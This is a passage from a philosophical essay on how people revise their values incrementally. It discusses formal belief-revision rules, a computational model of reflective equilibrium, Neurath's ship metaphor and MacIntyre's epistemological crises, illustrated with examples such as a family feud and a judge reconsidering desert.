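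Measuring from the start works only if he carries forward everything he has learned since. Otherwise each new discovery would cancel the ones before it. At every stage he has to find the ranking closest to V₀ among those that agree with *all* the discoveries he still accepts. To do that he needs a record of V₀ and of those discoveries, which few people keep.

V₀ also has no special authority. It contains whatever Martin thought when he began to count, including anything he had absorbed without thinking. A less demanding practice would be to write a dated list of his values, compare lists every few years, and ask what he learned that explains each difference. He needn't undo a change just because it is large. But a difference he can't explain may be a leftover, like his preference for protection over desert.

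### Staying between two rankings

Drift would be less worrying if every step had to go in a direction that the person could defend. Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, works out what such a rule implies. In the model, a person chooses before and after being prompted to think harder about one of two considerations, with the same options and facts each time. Ertemel calls the considerations Now and Hereafter, partly because of an application in Islamic economics. For example, a household with a little money to spare might choose between replacing a car that still works and giving more to charity.

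Under Ertemel's rule, the household can reverse a preference only if the option that moves up is better by the consideration the prompt emphasised, but it doesn't have to reverse any.

Suppose the household ranks a new car first, a visit to a lonely grandmother second and a larger donation third. By the emphasised consideration alone, the order is visit, donation, car. Both orders put the visit above the donation, so the household has to keep that preference. This leaves it three rankings:

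- car, visit, donation
- visit, car, donation
- visit, donation, car

All three lie between the two orders in an exact sense. If the emphasised order has no ties, Ertemel proves that the rule holds exactly when

d(old, emphasised) = d(old, new) + d(new, emphasised).

The household therefore never reverses a pair on which the two orders agree. If further prompts emphasise the same consideration, it also never undoes a reversal, so over the whole series it can make at most d(old, emphasised) reversals, which is two here.

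This rules out aimless changes, but the revisions may still add up to a very large change. If the emphasised order is the exact opposite of Irene's ranking, the two disagree about every pair, and all 3,628,800 possible rankings lie between them. Ertemel doesn't claim to settle how far a person should go, and the model doesn't cover cases like Martin's, where someone learns a new fact.

### When the order of discoveries matters

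Small steps can also go wrong because of the order in which they come. One defence of minimal change holds that a person's state of mind includes both her beliefs and an ordering of the possibilities by how plausible she finds them. This ordering guides her later revisions, and new information should disturb it as little as possible. Rott and Craig Boutilier had both developed methods of this kind. Rott replies that such methods have unacceptable consequences over a series of revisions, because they treat older and newer information incoherently.

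He illustrates it with an example by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. Someone with no opinions about Fred learns that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, and then that Fred is not a bird. She should still believe that Fred is red, but she doesn't, because of how she reorders the four things Fred could be. Each time she learns something, she moves the most plausible possibilities that fit it to the top and leaves the rest in order.

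| She has just learned | Most plausible | Next | Least plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | All four equally | | |
| Fred is a bird | Red bird, other bird | Red non-bird, other non-bird | |
| Fred is red | Red bird | Other bird | Red non-bird, other non-bird |
| Fred is not a bird | Red non-bird, other non-bird | Red bird | Other bird |

When she learned that Fred is red, she had to move only the possibility that he is a red bird. She thought he was a bird, so she didn't need to separate the two possibilities in which he isn't one, and she left them tied. Once she learns that he isn't a bird, only those tied possibilities remain, so she no longer has an opinion about his colour.

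If she had learned the first two things in the opposite order, she would have kept the belief. Learning first that Fred is red would have made a red non-bird more plausible than a non-red one, and later revisions would not have changed that.

The same could happen with values. Suppose Nadia starts with no opinions and follows this rule. She becomes convinced that taxes should be higher and then, for unrelated reasons, that the death penalty is wrong. If she later changes her mind about taxes, she also loses her opposition to the death penalty, merely because she formed that view after the one about taxes.

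Rott thinks the rule can also make someone hold on to a belief for too long. A man believes that Barney is either French or Flemish. He learns that Barney isn't French and concludes that Barney is Flemish. Then he learns that Barney isn't Flemish and concludes that Barney is French. He accepts each piece of news so weakly that the next one overturns it, but he never gives up his belief that Barney is one or the other.

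Logicians have since found rules that do better. Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, call the rule in the table *natural revision* and point out that it violates a condition called Independence, which says that if learning B wouldn't lead a person to reject A, she should still believe A after learning A and then B. Two rival rules satisfy this condition. Under either rule, someone who learns that Fred is red also ranks the red non-bird above the other non-bird, even though she thinks Fred is a bird. This is a larger change than she needs at the time, but it lets her keep believing later that Fred is red.

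It also matters whether someone learns things separately or as a package. In another example that Chandler and Booth discuss, someone comes to believe that a circuit's adder and multiplier are both working, then finds that the multiplier is broken. If she accepted "both parts work" as one claim, then under a standard condition on repeated revision she loses confidence in the adder as well. If she accepted two separate claims at the same time, she can keep the one about the adder. Similarly, when someone adopts values as a package, such as a ranking copied from a training manual, rejecting one can undermine the rest.

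### When every small change makes things worse

Luca grew up in a feuding family. He believes that he must avenge any injury to a relative, and he despises men who let an injury pass. Suppose we use invented numbers to score how well he could live with each combination of these attitudes.

| | Despises men who refuse revenge | Doesn't despise them |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes revenge** | 5 | 4 |
| **Refuses revenge** | 2 | 9 |

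He starts at 5. If he refuses revenge but still despises men who refuse it, he despises himself, and his score falls to 2. If he stops despising them but goes on taking revenge, he risks prison for something he no longer admires, and his score falls to 4. Changing both at once would raise his score to 9. But someone who makes only one change at a time, and only if it raises his score, will never reach 9.

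Mathematicians call Luca's position a *local optimum* because it is better than everything one step away but worse than something further off. Following the maxim of minimal mutilation makes it harder for him to leave, because he tries the smallest changes first and stops when one of them removes the conflict. If his sister begs him to spare her fiancé's brother, he can make an exception for that one man and carry on with the feud.

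Someone revising her values can't try every change that involves several of them at once. If she has twenty values and could keep or drop each one, she has 20 single changes and 190 pairs to consider, but 1,048,575 combinations in all.

Luca would at least be better off by his own standards if he changed. In 2010 the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath described someone with a worse problem. He starts from moral judgements he has carefully considered, and one of them is that people are sometimes required to kill at random. If his other judgements fit this one, he may apply Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium without a mistake and still finish with principles that endorse it. Kelly and McGrath conclude that following the method perfectly isn't enough to make a person's views reasonable, because it also matters whether the judgements he began with were reasonable to hold.

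A defender might reply that no real person could fit such a judgement into a coherent outlook. That is probably true of killing at random, but the reply is less convincing for feuds and slavery, which whole societies have fitted into otherwise orderly moral views.

### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

How often does step-by-step revision get stuck, and how much does it matter where a person begins? Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a model in which a computer can test this. It contains a fixed pool of sentences and the logical relations between them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts, which may conflict. Her *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. The model scores the two together:

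Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness.

*Account* is how well the theory's consequences match her commitments. *Systematicity* is higher for a theory with few principles and many consequences. The three weights add up to 1.

*Faithfulness* measures how much of her starting point survives. If she has given up or now denies *g* of her initial commitments, and the pool contains *N* sentences (counting a sentence and its denial as one), then

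faithfulness = 1 − (g / N)².

Beisbart and colleagues always measure change from the commitments a person began with, so she can't hide a large change by making it in small steps. They don't penalize new commitments. They square the number of losses, so each loss adds more to the penalty than the one before. In a pool of seven sentences, the first loss adds 1/49, the second 3/49 and the third 5/49.

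They mention two reasons for valuing faithfulness to the initial commitments. The first is that these commitments have some credibility, which Brandt denied. The second is that they define the topic, so someone who moves too far from them has changed the subject. The second gives Ruth a good reason to keep asking about punishment, but not to keep any particular answer.

The person in the model holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score, then holds that theory fixed and picks the best commitments. She repeats these steps until neither changes anything. The score never falls, and Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always ends.

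In one of their examples, with the letters changed here, a person accepts a, b, c, d and e. Principle P implies a, b and c but rules out d. Principle Q implies c, d and e but rules out b. P and Q contradict each other. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. In the run they describe, she proceeds as follows:

1. She adopts Q, together with a as a separate principle.
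2. She gives up b and accepts its denial, to match her theory.
3. She drops a as a principle, because one principle is simpler than two.
4. She gives up a as a commitment, although nothing contradicts it.

If she had started with P instead, she would have kept a and b, denied d and given up e. The two outcomes have the same score, and which one she reaches depends on chance.

The last step is a close decision. By giving up a, she gains 0.35 × 1/49 in account and loses 0.1 × 3/49 in faithfulness, so she does it only because 0.35 is more than 0.3. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.12 and account had the same weight as before, she would have kept a. Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, though they don't claim to know what the weights should be.

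They ran the process from 500 random starting points, and in 95 per cent of cases it ended in a state with the highest possible score. When they kept to their four examples and varied the weights instead, the figure was 88 per cent. The remaining runs stopped where Luca did, in a state where changing the theory or the commitments alone would not have raised the score but changing both together would have.

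These figures probably make small steps look safer than they are. The person in the model compares every possible theory, and then every possible set of commitments, before she moves. Beisbart and colleagues admit that this is very demanding, and suggest a version in which she may change only one commitment at a time. That version would stop everywhere the original process does, and could also stop where the original would have found a better set of commitments.

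Later work gives more reason for caution. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants under many conditions. The results depended so heavily on the weights and the number of sentences that they drew no general conclusion about how well any version performs.

In some of the variants the penalties are linear, so each additional loss adds the same penalty. *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, an appendix to their report, proves that the best states then change abruptly at one point. If account has more weight than faithfulness, the theory in every best state fits the commitments perfectly. If faithfulness has more weight, every best state is as faithful as possible to the initial commitments. A single initial commitment that the theory doesn't support shows why. Keeping it adds a penalty equal to the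 weight of account, and giving it up adds one equal to the weight of faithfulness. Without squaring, this comparison is the same for every such commitment. A small difference in how much someone values her starting point can therefore determine whether she defers to it completely.

People who start with different views also tend to end with different views. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, found that reflective equilibrium increases agreement but doesn't lead everyone to the same result. Using a separate model, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found that a community has surprising difficulty settling on a small number of equilibria, even when every member reaches one.

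None of this answers Kelly and McGrath, and the model helps to explain why. It tends to discard initial commitments that have little connection with the others, so it would probably drop a lone belief in killing at random. But it would probably keep a cruel commitment that follows from a simple principle if that principle also implies much else the person accepts.

### Replacing planks at sea

In *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, Zovko and Renić (2024) object that nobody can rebuild a ship plank by plank on the open sea. Removing a plank would let water in and sink the ship, so sailors take ships into dock for such work. Zovko and Renić add that Neurath spent most of his life in a mountainous country, and they find it odd that philosophers who call themselves empiricists never checked whether it could be done.

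This is too strong if taken literally. Carpenters on wooden ships repaired damage at sea, including holes in the hull. Neurath also anticipated part of the objection in 1921, when he wrote that where a beam comes out "a new one must at once be put there".

But as the objection suggests, Neurath's wording doesn't settle what the crew should do when a new beam won't fit. They can replace a beam at once only if the new one fits the beams around it, and sometimes they have to change those too. Luca faces this difficulty because he can't give up revenge while keeping contempt. He needs to have a replacement for both ready before he gives up either, perhaps by spending a year among people who settle their quarrels in court. Neurath seems to have allowed for changing connected parts together. In 1944 he imagined sailors who use drifting timber to change the skeleton and hull of a clumsy round vessel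 until it is shaped more like a fish.

People can also do something a little like going into dock. If Ruth took six months' leave from the bench, she could try out the view that nobody deserves to suffer, and nobody would go to prison or go free because of it. She would still have only her own values and beliefs to think with, so it wouldn't be the fresh start that Neurath ruled out. But she could question more of them at once, because nobody would depend on the result for a while.

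### Signs that a larger rebuild is due

Since a larger change takes more effort and is harder to check, people need some way of telling when small ones have stopped working. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre discussed this in a 1977 essay on "epistemological crises". In his example, a man believes that his employer and colleagues value him highly, and then he is suddenly dismissed. He has more than one false belief to correct, because he now sees that remarks he took for years as signs of respect fit other interpretations equally well. As a result, he no longer knows how to read the people around him.

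MacIntyre thought that such a man recovers by finding a new account of his past, one that explains both how he could reasonably have believed what he did and how he came to be so badly misled. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre applied the idea to whole traditions of thought. A tradition is in crisis when it stops making progress by its own standards. Its methods no longer settle disagreements, and using them only exposes more contradictions.

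Four signs for a single person follow fairly naturally from this:

- After each repair, much the same conflict comes back somewhere else.
- Most of her recent repairs fail the test for patches.
- The ways of settling hard cases that she used to trust now give different answers on different days.
- An outlook that she doesn't share can explain why hers keeps failing, and hers can't.

The last sign is the strongest, because the others may only mean that she is tired or has had a run of unusual cases. But all four depend on something going wrong, so they don't help a person whose bad values fit together well. Luca might see none of them until he meets someone who lives differently and finds himself envying that person.

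MacIntyre's requirement also guards against changing too much. Someone who throws out her old values in a single evening and can say only that they were stupid hasn't explained why she held them, and may be about to make the same kind of mistake again.

Ruth could also watch the direction of her exceptions. Suppose she adopts (2a), that nobody deserves to suffer for an act they did not choose. She then excuses the hypnotised man, who in some sense did choose, then the burglar whose upbringing a scientist arranged, and then a burglar whose parents beat him. Each exception is small and defensible, but they all excuse people because of what caused their choices, and a few more would cover most of the defendants in her court. She would be approaching Pereboom's view one exception at a time, and would do better to stop and consider that view as a whole, including whether it can explain why desert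 seemed so obvious to her for twenty years.
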